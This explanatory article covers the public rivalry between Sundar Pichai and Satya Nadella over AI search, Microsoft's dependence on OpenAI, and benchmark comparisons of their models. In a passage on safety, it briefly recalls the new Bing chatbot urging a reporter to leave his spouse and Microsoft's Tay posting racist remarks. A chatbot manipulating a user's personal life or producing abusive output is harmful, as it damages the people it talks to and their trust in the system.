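# Sundar Pichai's public rivalry with Satya Nadella and Microsoft over AI

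## Nadella's challenge of February 2023 and his case for it

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Google's, Sundar Pichai, have sparred in public over artificial intelligence since February 2023. That month Microsoft built an AI chatbot into Bing, its search engine, and Nadella told an interviewer that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Pichai has answered him several times. Their remarks concern whose AI models are better and whether the competition changed how quickly and carefully Google released its models.

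Nadella became Microsoft's chief executive in 2014. He oversaw engineering when Microsoft was building Bing in the mid-2000s, according to a Bloomberg interview from the week of the launch, reprinted by TechCentral. Pichai has led Google since 2015 and also heads its parent company, Alphabet. Microsoft's largest business is cloud computing, which means renting out computing power, and it sells this under the name Azure. Google earns most of its money from the advertisements beside its search results. At the time of the launch, Google held 93% of the world search market and Bing held 3%, according to figures from the web-analytics firm Statcounter in The Irish Times' *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times interview with Nadella.

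The large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to produce and analyse language, seemed to threaten this position. During training the system repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage and adjusts itself when it is wrong. After training on enough books, encyclopaedia entries and web pages, it can write fluent prose on request, though some of what it writes is false. In November 2022 OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that let anyone put questions to such a model in ordinary language. It gave people an answer instead of the list of links they got from a search engine.

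Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained its models (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*). Its total investment had reached about $3 billion when it announced a further $10 billion in January 2023, according to Bove (2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). The partnership let Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its own products.

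Microsoft introduced a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Users could type a long question, read a written answer with links to its sources, and ask follow-up questions in a chat window. Another version, built into Microsoft's Edge browser, summarised whatever page the user had open. Both used a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT's, which Microsoft had adapted to draw on search results. Most people could try only a few queries before joining a waiting list. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before.

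### The "dance" remark

A few hours after the presentation, Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, interviewed Nadella. In the interview, published as *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, Patel noted that relations between the two companies had been fairly calm lately and asked whether a direct attack on Google's most important product would change that.

Nadella began by saying that he had "the greatest of admirations" for Google and a lot of respect for Pichai and his team. He said he had worked on search for 20 years and had been waiting for a day like this one, but Google was still "the 800-pound gorilla", meaning a competitor too big to ignore. He hoped that Microsoft's innovation would make Google "want to come out and show that they can dance". He added, "I want people to know that we made them dance," and said he thought that would be a great day.

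In context, Nadella was expressing a hope about how Google would respond. He was claiming the credit in advance, but he was not announcing that Microsoft had won anything. The Verge's editors ran a pull quote that joined the gorilla line to the last part of the remark and left out "I hope". Bove, writing three days after the launch, kept the hope and put it in the headline. By October, Oreskovic (2023), in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*, was describing Nadella as "triumphantly crowing" about his power over Google, and the remark has mostly been repeated as a boast since.

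Even the full text leaves Nadella's tone open to dispute. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted the whole passage in *Bing When You're Winning* and still heard hubris mixed with marketing. He thought Nadella sounded like a man who finally had a winning hand. But when CNBC asked Nadella on launch day how long he would need to dethrone Google, he replied that dethroning anybody was not his priority, according to the transcript Fortt published in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*.

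### Why a small share looked like an advantage

Behind Nadella's bravado was a commercial argument that began with the size of the market. He called search the largest software category there is. Microsoft's finance executives gave investors figures the same day, in the *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023). Advertisers had spent over half a trillion dollars online in 2022, about 40% of it on search, so each percentage point of the search market was worth some $2 billion a year in revenue.

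Microsoft had little of that money. Patel put Bing's revenue at $11 billion a year, and Nadella answered "Something like that." But Bing already made a profit and had few users to lose. Each user who switched from Google would bring Microsoft new advertising revenue. If that revenue exceeded the cost of answering the user's questions, the difference would add to Microsoft's gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. Google, by contrast, had to protect every user and all of its margin. Nadella called this contest "asymmetric" in the Financial Times interview.

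AI made the asymmetry worse for Google because a written answer costs more to produce than a page of links. The model computes each user's answer piece by piece on expensive chips. Nadella predicted that the gross margin of search would "drop forever", and said he would accept the damage to his own search business for a chance to take business from Google.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people make 100 billion searches a year, 95 billion with the incumbent and 5 billion with the challenger. An ordinary search earns 3 cents from advertising and costs 1 cent to serve, leaving 2 cents. An AI answer also earns 3 cents but costs 2 cents to serve, leaving 1 cent.

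| Invented scenario | Incumbent's yearly margin | Challenger's yearly margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both offer ordinary search | $1.90 billion | $0.10 billion |
| Both switch to AI answers, nobody moves | $0.95 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Both switch, 10 billion searches move to the challenger | $0.85 billion | $0.15 billion |

The switch halves both companies' margin to 1 cent a search. The challenger can make up the loss by doubling its share from 5% to 10%, and any share beyond that increases its profit. The incumbent can't make up its loss this way, because it would need 190 billion searches to earn what it did before, and the whole market has only 100 billion.

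On the same numbers, an incumbent that kept ordinary search and lost those 10 billion searches would still make $1.70 billion, twice what it would make by copying the challenger. The challenger can therefore squeeze the incumbent's profit only if so many users leave that the incumbent has to copy it. Nadella's "forever" also looks too strong given what his own finance team told investors. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected the cost of each AI answer to fall with scale. Her colleague Phil Ockenden expected fewer advertisements, each worth more, and both effects would apply to Google as well.

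Nadella had experienced this kind of squeeze himself. Microsoft once had a large share of the market for server software, with what he called great gross margins, and then had to move to a cloud business with about a quarter of those margins. He told Patel the change was "pretty harsh". Hood added another advantage of having a small share, unrelated to margins: the company can experiment and release new features quickly.

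### The case for the public, and safety

Nadella also argued that closer competition would benefit everyone outside the two companies. Users would get better products, publishers would receive visitors from several search engines instead of depending on one, and advertisers would pay lower prices because sellers would compete for their business.

Patel asked why anyone would click through to a site that tested gaming televisions if Bing had already listed the ten best. Nadella replied that every answer carried links, that Microsoft tracked the traffic it sent out, and that Bing would "live and die" by its ability to get publishers' content seen. Later evidence favours Patel's concern. Statcounter's *Frequently Asked Questions* put the Bing chatbot's share of traffic to its network of more than a million websites at less than 0.01%. Google's AI answers seem to have a similar effect. In Pew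 Research Center browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025, cited in Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026), people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits where Google showed an AI summary and in 15% where it didn't. The summaries may not have caused this difference, because people may click less anyway on the questions that trigger them.

Patel asked how Microsoft could vouch for the safety of technology from a company it didn't own. Nadella said that OpenAI had been thinking about safety since its founding and that Microsoft had followed published principles since 2016. He then listed the safeguards: care over the quality and origin of the training text, human feedback to shape the model, software that catches harmful or biased content while the model is running, and further protection in the product itself. Tying answers to search results was also meant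 to help.

He also argued that companies had to release AI to make it safe. At the launch he said that nobody could fit AI to human preferences and social norms in a laboratory, and that "You have to do that out in the world." He told CNBC that companies had to get these systems out "safely" and start safety work while building the model. The argument has some force, because millions of users will find faults that a test team misses. It also suits a company in a hurry, and it makes the public part of the test. Jason Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner whom O'Brien interviewed, recalled Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post racist and sexist remarks in 2016, and warned that inaccurate answers could hurt Microsoft's reputation again. Siegler recalled that the new Bing was soon urging a New York Times reporter to leave his spouse.

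### Nadella in court

On 2 October 2023 Nadella testified in Washington in the US government's antitrust case over Google search. The Justice Department and a group of states argued that Google kept its dominance unlawfully by paying Apple and other companies to make Google the default search engine on their devices. Google answered that people chose its search engine because it was better, and that they could easily switch.

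When a government lawyer, Adam Severt, raised the "dance" remark, Nadella backed away from it a little, according to *Satya Nadella tells a court that Bing is worse than Google* (Pierce, 2023). He attributed it to the "exuberance" of someone with about 3% of the market. *Microsoft CEO decries "vicious cycle" of Google search dominance* (Axios, 2023) gives a fuller quotation, in which that person thought "maybe I'll have 3.5% share".

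His reasoning had also reversed. In February he had said that Google's advantage as the incumbent would matter less this time. Now he described a loop in which the default search engine gets most of the searches, those searches supply data and attract advertisers, the data improves the results, and better results bring in more searches. A company outside the loop is stuck in what he called a "vicious cycle". He feared that AI would worsen it, both by reinforcing the existing defaults and because Google could pay publishers for exclusive use of the text that language models need. Nadella testified that publishers were already telling him of such offers and asking Microsoft to match them. Google had not commented on that claim when Search Engine Land's *Microsoft CEO* reported it.

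The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In February Nadella explained how much each new user would be worth to Microsoft. By October he no longer assumed that a better product would be enough to win users over, and he explained why they weren't coming.

Nadella had good reason to sound beaten, however. Google was arguing that chatbots such as ChatGPT had made search more competitive, so a confident Nadella would have helped its defence. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) made this point at the time, and Axios noted that his doubts about AI bolstered the government's case. He also had a reason to sound confident in February, when he was promoting a product.

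Google's lawyer, John Schmidtlein, spent nearly two hours questioning Nadella about Microsoft's mistakes in search and mobile phones. Nadella conceded that Bing's share was below 20% even on Windows computers, where Microsoft makes it the default, and that deals to make it the default on some phones had gained it little. He replied that a share in the teens on Windows, against low single digits on mobile, showed that defaults work. Defaults probably have some effect, but most Windows users had chosen Google over the default, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that defaults are "the only thing that matter".

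### Bing's share since the launch

Statcounter's figures offer a check on both the February hopes and the October gloom, but they measure clicks rather than searches. The firm records a visit when someone clicks from a search engine to a site that carries its tracking code. It doesn't count a person who reads Bing's written answer and clicks on nothing, so the figures probably understate how much people use AI search. Microsoft has disputed the figures in the past, but GeekWire considered the discrepancy too small to change the picture of Google's dominance.

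On this measure, the new Bing changed almost nothing at first. Bing had about 3% before the launch and 3% in September 2023, just before Nadella testified. Its share then rose from 3.37% to 3.97% over 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google & Bing Search Engine Market Share Data Over The Year* (2025), and so passed the 3.5% he had joked about in court. In October 2026 Bing had 4.8% and Google 91.05%, in the Statcounter data that Searchlab compiled. Nearly all of Bing's share comes from desktop computers, where it had 15%, against 0.6% on phones. The latest desktop number may be unreliable, because Statcounter's series jumps from 8.91% to 14.65% between August and September 2026, which looks more like a change in the measurement than in people's habits.

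Revenue is another measure of Microsoft's search share, and it doesn't depend on clicks. PPC Land reported from Microsoft's annual filing that its search advertising brought in $15.2 billion in the financial year to June 2026, up from roughly $11 billion at the time of the launch. At Microsoft's rate of $2 billion per point of market share, the extra $4 billion or so would equal about two points of the 2022 market. Advertisers' total spending on search was growing in 2022 and Microsoft expected it to keep growing, so the gain in share is likely to be smaller.

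## Pichai's replies and his case for moving at Google's own pace

Pichai has answered the "dance" remark briefly and politely, mostly when interviewers brought it up. He justified Google's pace elsewhere in those interviews, explaining why he thought the company did not need to be first.

### The replies, 2023 to 2025

Pichai first replied to Nadella's remark in May 2023, the day after Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. Google had just announced AI features across its products, including the Search Generative Experience, which added AI-written answers with links to its search results. Patel, who had interviewed Nadella in February, interviewed Pichai for The Verge's podcast Decoder, in the episode *Google's Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft*. Patel repeated the remark from memory, saying "I want Google to dance" where Nadella had said "I hope".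 He asked how Pichai had felt when he heard it and whether Google was dancing.

Pichai said that he respected Nadella, and that Nadella had made the remark partly so that Patel would ask Pichai about it. He said Google had started work on the new search the year before, and that in such moments he had to "separate the signal from the noise". To him, the signal was a new way to make search better, which Google had to get right, and the rest was noise.

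Pichai never said whether Microsoft had made Google "dance." The 2022 starting date suggests it hadn't, but ChatGPT also came out that year, so Google may already have had a reason to hurry when it began.

On 12 June 2023 Pichai gave Bloomberg much the same answer about Nadella's motive and added, "It's all part of the game," according to the business news site PYMNTS. He was more open this time about Google's pace, saying the company had "been cautious", had sometimes chosen not to release a product first, and would keep taking its time.

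Emily Chang raised the subject again in May 2024 on Bloomberg's interview programme The Circuit. She said that Nadella had had some "fighting words and moves" and asked who was really choosing the dance music. Pichai replied that one way to "do the wrong thing" was "listening to noise out there and playing to someone else's dance music". Chang suggested that he was listening to his own music, and he agreed. Some reports quote him as saying "go wrong", but the transcript of the recording, Bloomberg's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai and the Future of Search* (2024), and The American Bazaar (2024) both have "do the wrong thing".

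He was blunter that December, when he offered to compare Google's models with Microsoft's own. In May 2025, David Friedberg, a host of the All-In podcast, asked him about Nadella, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Pichai said he was fortunate to know them all, and joked that "maybe only one of them has invited me to a dance", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025). Friedberg hadn't brought up the dance remark, which Pichai had called noise for two years.

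Chang raised the subject again at a Bloomberg conference in June 2025, asking whether Google was getting better at choosing its own dance music. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Pichai talked about the progress of Gemini, Google's family of models, and did not address the metaphor.

### Winning from behind

Chang had also suggested to Pichai in 2024 that Google had missed the big moment and ChatGPT had taken it. Pichai answered that Google hadn't been the first company to offer search, email or a web browser. Google Search, Gmail and Chrome are now among the most widely used products of their kind.

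But these are three successes chosen from a longer record. On a podcast in April 2026, Pichai himself recalled Google Video, which Google was building when YouTube appeared. Google bought YouTube in 2006 rather than overtaking it. It would struggle to buy a leading AI company now, because by mid-2025 US judges had ruled in two separate cases that it held monopolies in search and in part of the advertising market.

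Google was also in a different position when it entered search, email and browsers, because it was taking users from other companies and had little to lose. In 2023 it was the incumbent, and search was the business at risk. Pichai likes to point out that Google didn't exist when the internet arrived, but that is an awkward precedent for him, because the companies that did exist lost ground to a newcomer. In June 2025 he told Chang he had no doubt that a company nobody had yet heard of would be dominant in AI within three years. If he's right, being an established company is a bigger risk for Google than being late.

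Smartphones make a closer comparison. Google was already large, with a search business to protect, when Apple released the iPhone in 2007. Google released Android a year later, and within a few years it was the most widely used phone software in the world. Pichai told Bloomberg in June 2023 that he felt "better positioned" for AI than Google had been for mobile. Pastis (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai*, granted that Google had adapted impressively but noted that other people were running the company then. Google also gave Android away to phone makers desperate for something to sell against the iPhone, and it's hard to name a similar group that was waiting for a Google chatbot in 2023.

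Pichai's better argument was that Google was late with a product but not with the technology. Its researchers invented the transformer, the model design that the "T" in ChatGPT stands for, and Google used transformers to improve its search results years before ChatGPT. It also designed its own AI chips and had six products with more than 2 billion users each. These advantages, much more than the history of browsers, explain why Google could hope to catch up.

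### A child's medicine

In both 2023 interviews, Pichai used the example of a parent asking Google how much Tylenol, a painkiller, to give a three-year-old. "There's no room to get that wrong," he told Bloomberg. He told Patel that it was acceptable for a model to "hallucinate", or make things up, when someone wanted help with a poem, but not when they wanted a dose.

Google's remedy in search is grounding, which checks what the model writes against the pages that the search engine has found and ranked, and shows the reader links to them. When Chang asked in 2024 whether language models would ever be perfectly right, Pichai thought they could be if the product tied the answer to supporting sources, but not if the model answered alone. His view is optimistic, because the links help only readers who follow them, and people in the Pew browsing data clicked less often when an AI summary appeared.

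The medicine example is a good reason for caution in search, where people come for facts, but it fits Bard less well. Google opened Bard to a waiting list of users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, after trying it with selected testers, including about 80,000 of its own employees. Pichai still warned staff in a memo that "Things will go wrong", according to Fortune (2023). Two months later he told Patel that Bard had sent him to a shopping page that didn't exist. He described Bard as a "sandbox", separate from search, where Google could try out what was possible, but a parent could ask Bard the Tylenol question too.

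In June 2023 Pichai presented Google's lateness as a choice, but his later accounts only partly support this. At Dreamforce, a business technology conference, in October 2025, he credited OpenAI with going first. He said Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, but that it "still had a lot of issues", NDTV reported. He gave more detail in *The history and future of AI at Google, with Sundar Pichai* (2026), an episode of Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA running internally before ChatGPT came out, and in 2022 it let the public try a restricted version. Pichai said the version he saw inside the company was "a lot more toxic". Google hadn't yet put a complete version through the training in which a model learns from people's ratings to give answers they prefer.

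So Google had a working chatbot and good reasons not to release it. But Pichai also told Cheeky Pint that there may have been "a signal we were missing". Each new generation of models improved more visibly at writing code than at ordinary language, and OpenAI could see this through its work with GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers. To that extent, Google was late because it underestimated what it had, not because it was cautious.

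### Which risks he means

When Pichai defends Google's pace, he cites the risk that a product will give a wrong or offensive answer. Such an answer can harm the person who asked and damage Google's reputation. People who worry about AI more broadly fear that criminals will use it to attack computer systems, that it will put many people out of work, or that humans will lose control of it. Preventing wrong answers does little about these risks, since a model that always gave the correct dose of Tylenol could still help someone break into a hospital's network.

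Pichai has also talked about AI's wider risks, though not as his reason for releasing products later. In an April 2023 CBS News interview, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, he said he saw "a mismatch" between the speed of the technology and society's ability to adapt. He was still optimistic, because more people had started worrying early about AI than about any earlier technology. BNN Bloomberg reported that he cautioned companies against getting swept up in competition. He also called it "a reasonable perspective" that nobody should wait until such a technology is very powerful before first releasing it, because society would then have no time to adapt.

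That last argument, that society needs to adapt to AI, came from OpenAI. It favours releasing AI early, while it is still weak, and resembles Nadella's case for releasing AI to make it safe. It gave Pichai a reason not to wait, despite the danger of wrong answers. He told Patel in May 2023 that simply holding AI back wasn't the right answer, partly because of its geopolitical implications.

A year later Chang asked him whether concerns about human extinction were legitimate. He thought "we are far away from needing to think about things like that". But he expected countries, including China, to need a framework for cooperating on AI safety, as they have to some extent on nuclear technology, and he said that society shouldn't rely on trusting companies. By April 2026 one of the wider risks seemed much closer to him. He told Cheeky Pint that AI models were going to "break pretty much all software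 out there", and might have done so already, and that the world would need more coordination on security, "which is not happening today". More accurate models wouldn't remove this danger, because it comes from models that work well.

### How much a short lead matters

Pichai's other argument was that AI was still in "the earliest possible stages", as he told Chang in 2024. He said people were focusing on what was a "micro moment" compared with what lay ahead.

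A lead of a few months matters little if users can switch easily and nothing helps the leader stay ahead. But if chatbots have a loop like the one Nadella described in court, in which data from more users improves the product, ChatGPT's early lead could last for years. Pichai's view was at least consistent with Google's defence in court that switching was easy.

Friedberg cited court evidence that in March 2025 Google's Gemini app had 350 million monthly users and ChatGPT had 600 million. Google had gained its audience in two years but was still well behind. Pichai answered that Google's most widely used AI product was probably search itself, where over 1.5 billion people were using AI Overviews, the written answers that now appear above many results. Google shows AI Overviews to people who came to search, so that figure doesn't measure how many of them would have picked Google's AI over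 a rival's.

Google's costs did fall with time, if Pichai's account is right. He told Friedberg that the cost of serving a given query had fallen dramatically in 18 months, and that Google's advertising revenue was about the same with AI Overviews as without them. He was more concerned about the speed of answers than their cost. In the previous section's invented example, if the cost of an AI answer falls from 2 cents to 1, the incumbent's margin returns to 2 cents a search and Nadella's squeeze disappears. Pichai gave no figures that would let outsiders check how far costs had fallen.

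The weakness of the "early" argument is that it has no end date. Pichai was still saying "it's still early days" about ChatGPT's success in May 2025, and without a date, no rival's lead could last long enough to prove him wrong. His spending suggests that he didn't think Google had unlimited time. Google's yearly capital spending rose from $20 billion to $75 billion in a few years, and he planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026.

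### The criticism from inside Google

Some current and former employees criticised Pichai's leadership as too cautious and too dependent on consensus, and said this was one reason Google had lost the early lead to ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Sundar Pichai Lays Out His AI Roadmap* (2024). Chang asked Pichai about this criticism and read out harsher complaints, including that Google didn't have a single visionary leader.

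"The reality I think is quite different," Pichai said. He had turned the company sharply towards AI as one of his first acts as chief executive, and had also invested heavily in YouTube and cloud computing. He argued that the head of a large company makes fewer important decisions, but that each must be clear and the whole company must follow it. He built consensus to get the most out of those decisions. He added that technology companies have to decide and move fast.

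This is a fair defence of his strategy, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. His critics complained that Google had been slow to turn its research into a chatbot people could use, and a company can invest in AI early and still release it late. His answer is also hard to reconcile with what he told Bloomberg eleven months earlier, that Google had been cautious and would continue to take its time. He can defend both statements if he means that Google should take big risks on research and small ones on products used by billions of people. But then the employees were right that Google had been cautious about releasing products, and they disagreed with him only about whether it should have been.

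When Chang raised the criticism again in June 2025, Pichai repeated that he had put Google at the forefront of AI. This time he added that the company had realised it needed to accelerate and that he had been working out how to make it move faster.

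## The offer to compare models, and how the two companies' models stand

In March 2024 Nadella said that Google "should have been the default winner" in AI. He was speaking on In Good Company, a podcast hosted by Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund that invests Norway's oil money. The setting was friendly, since Microsoft was the fund's largest holding, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's episode notes, *Microsoft Chairman & CEO*.

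Nadella said Google should have been the default winner in AI because it had the talent and the computing power and was "the vertically integrated player", meaning that it owned every stage of the business, from data and chips to models, products and distribution (Business Insider, *Satya Nadella says Google should've been the 'default winner'*, 2024). He also argued that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had made the field more competitive (Business Today, *‘Google should have been default winner…’*, 2024).

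The remark complimented Google but also implied a criticism of its managers, since a company that had every advantage and still wasn't winning had presumably wasted some of them. Business Insider noted that Pichai was already facing calls to step down that month.

### Pichai's offer

On 4 December 2024, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Pichai at the New York Times DealBook Summit and read him Nadella's remark. Pichai offered to compare "Microsoft's own models and our models any day, any time", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Philadelphia. He added that Microsoft was using "someone else's models".

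By limiting the comparison to Microsoft's "own" models, Pichai all but ensured that Google would win. Microsoft's best-known models at the time were the Phi family, small models built partly by distillation, or training one model on the output of another. They learned from OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Google unveiled Gemini 2.0 the same month and called it its most capable model yet. But people who used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, were mostly getting answers from OpenAI's models, so the useful comparison for them was between Gemini and OpenAI's models, which Pichai didn't offer.

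Microsoft couldn't have entered a serious model of its own in the comparison. Its agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and limited how large a model it could train. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described these terms to Fortune (2025) and called the size limit "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

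Pichai's offer also didn't answer Nadella's criticism. Nadella had asked, in effect, why Google wasn't winning despite having everything, and Pichai replied that Microsoft was missing something. According to PPC Land, he then defended Google's record by citing its research, six generations of its own AI chips and 15 products with more than 500 million users each. Nadella had listed similar advantages, but the two men disagreed about what Google had done with them.

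### Why Microsoft depended on OpenAI

Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI goes back to a weakness that its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, described in a June 2019 email to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates. Scott wrote that he had looked into the gap between Google's ability to train models and Microsoft's, and had become "very, very worried". The email became public in 2024 as evidence in the government's antitrust case against Google.

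Scott's example was BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. Microsoft knew the design, but it needed about six months to train its own copy because its computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google used that time to put BERT into its products and start on larger models. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted to do the OpenAI deal. Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI the following month.

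So Pichai's jibe was accurate, and Microsoft's leaders had known it for five years. They had decided that paying for access to another company's models was quicker than catching up alone.

### Owning models or licensing them

Pichai thinks owning the chips, the models and the products together is an advantage. A company that designs its own chips can fit them to its models and doesn't have to pay another chipmaker's profit margin. It can also put each new model into products people already use. Google told investors in early 2025 that its data centres delivered nearly four times as much computing power per unit of electricity as five years before. The figure compares Google only with its own past, so it doesn't establish a lead over anyone else. But it suggests how Google could have cut the cost of AI answers, a cost Nadella had hoped would hurt it.

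Nadella thought a partner's models had served Microsoft well. On the BG2 podcast in December 2024, he said that Microsoft and OpenAI had led for about two years with little competition, and he doubted anyone would get such a lead again. He also thinks much of the value lies in what companies build on top of models. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company that makes models might suffer a "winner's curse", because it does the hard work but a single copy could turn its model into a commodity. A company with useful data and good software around the model, he said, can switch to another one.

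The financial terms support Nadella's account of the partnership. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a more conventional company. Microsoft's stake was about 27%, which the companies valued at roughly $135 billion, about ten times the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had committed by early 2023. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032 and gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

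The companies loosened the arrangement again in April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence to use OpenAI's models, but the licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI became free to offer its products through any cloud provider, including Microsoft's competitors, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*.

Microsoft has since come to look more like Google. In *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), Microsoft AI listed "self-sufficiency across the entire stack" as one of its three principles and said it was designing its models together with its own chips. This counts against the stronger version of Nadella's argument, because if models were interchangeable commodities, Microsoft would have less reason to spend heavily on training them. A milder version remains plausible, because a company may want its own model to bargain with suppliers or do routine work cheaply, while buying the best model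 from someone else. Microsoft still sells other companies' models alongside its own.

### Microsoft's models from 2025 to 2026

Microsoft's early attempts relied on other developers. MAI-DS-R1, one of its 2025 models, was adapted from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In August 2025 Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, a text model it had trained itself on about 15,000 Nvidia chips. Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team that November, once the new terms allowed it. The team's first releases, in April 2026, were specialised models for transcribing speech, generating voices and making images. Suleyman told VentureBeat that the transcription model was the best in the world and ran on half as many chips as its leading competitors.

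Microsoft's first direct challenge to the leading text models was MAI-Thinking-1, which it presented on 2 June 2026 as one of seven new models. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Microsoft trained it from scratch without distilling anyone else's model. It has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only about 35 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* describes the project as "all about long term self-sufficiency". Customers could try the model in a public preview from August.

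On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released seven more models, including MAI Code 2, a programming model that GitHub made available in its Copilot coding assistant the same day (GitHub, 2026).

### What a comparison shows

Microsoft hasn't taken up Pichai's offer in its own publications. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the model of that name, compares it with systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese developers, but not with Gemini. Google had already published results on several of the same tests in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for a system released that February. The table combines the two companies' results and adds OpenAI's GPT-5.4, because Pichai's wording left out OpenAI's models.

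| Test | Task | MAI-Thinking-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 84.2% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Make changes to real software projects | 52.8% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands into a computer | 46.0% | 68.5% | 75.1% |

Gemini beat Microsoft's own model on all three tests, even though it was almost four months older. Gemini narrowly beat the OpenAI model on science but lost to it on both programming tests. Pichai would therefore still have won the contest he had proposed a year and a half earlier, but he could have lost one against the models that Microsoft licensed.

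Each developer measured its own model, and the conditions differed. Microsoft averaged four runs and gave its model only basic tools. It also ignored the time limits in Terminal-Bench, which can only have helped its score on that test. Google reported a single attempt on SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it used Terminus-2, a standard harness (the software that lets a model act on a computer).

The choice of harness can change a score a great deal. In Google's figures, OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on Terminal-Bench with Terminus-2 and 77.3% with OpenAI's own harness. Outside testers' results can also differ from a company's own. The research group Epoch AI lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76% on SWE-bench Verified, another programming test, where Google reported 80.6%.

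With differences that large, Gemini's 1.4-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro means almost nothing, and GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini on Terminal-Bench may come partly from its harness. Gemini's 22.5-point lead over Microsoft's model on Terminal-Bench is harder to explain that way. Microsoft said it hadn't trained the model on that kind of task. The ten-point gap in science is probably also real, because that test is a set of questions and answers and needs no harness.

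Size is a fairer objection. Microsoft describes MAI-Thinking-1 as a medium-sized model and mostly compares it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-range model at the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet in 49% of comparisons and Sonnet in 45%, but they preferred Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%. However, Pichai's offer wasn't limited to models of similar size, and by June 2026 the old contract no longer stopped Microsoft from training a larger model.

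### The newest models, and coding

MAI Code 2 suggests that Microsoft is catching up quickly, at least in programming. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) compares it with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and again leaves out Gemini. Aleinikov's *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (2026) breaks down the scores: across four programming tests, MAI Code 2 completed an average of 63.2% of tasks, against 64.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 65.3% for Opus 5.5.

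In June, MAI-Thinking-1 trailed Opus 4.6 by 19 points on Terminal-Bench. Five months later, MAI Code 2 led Opus 5.5 by 84.6% to 78.7% on a newer version of that test. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Microsoft ran the models in its own Copilot software the second time. MAI Code 2 did worse on SWE-Atlas, where it scored 43.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 57.5%. Microsoft said it hadn't yet tuned the model for scientific research or for very long tasks that an AI carries out alone. As of 21 November, TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026) had found no independent test of the model.

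Price is Microsoft's main selling point. Microsoft put the cost of an average task at 31 cents for MAI Code 2 and $6.31 for Opus 5.5, so its model costs about 5% as much. Aleinikov pointed out that this figure relies on a half-price promotion that ends in May 2027. At the full rate, MAI Code 2 would cost about 10% as much. Even then, a company with thousands of routine programming jobs might reasonably accept a slightly worse model. Pichai offered to compare only the models' quality, which would leave out the difference in price.

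In July 2026 Pichai said that Google was not losing the AI race but conceded that it had to improve at coding. In Google's own February results, Gemini 3.1 Pro led most of the models in its model card on science and abstract reasoning, but it came behind two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. If Microsoft accepted the offer now, it would probably do best at programming. Its November figures can't show whether it would win, because Microsoft tested no Gemini model and Google has since moved on to Gemini 4.

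### Safety

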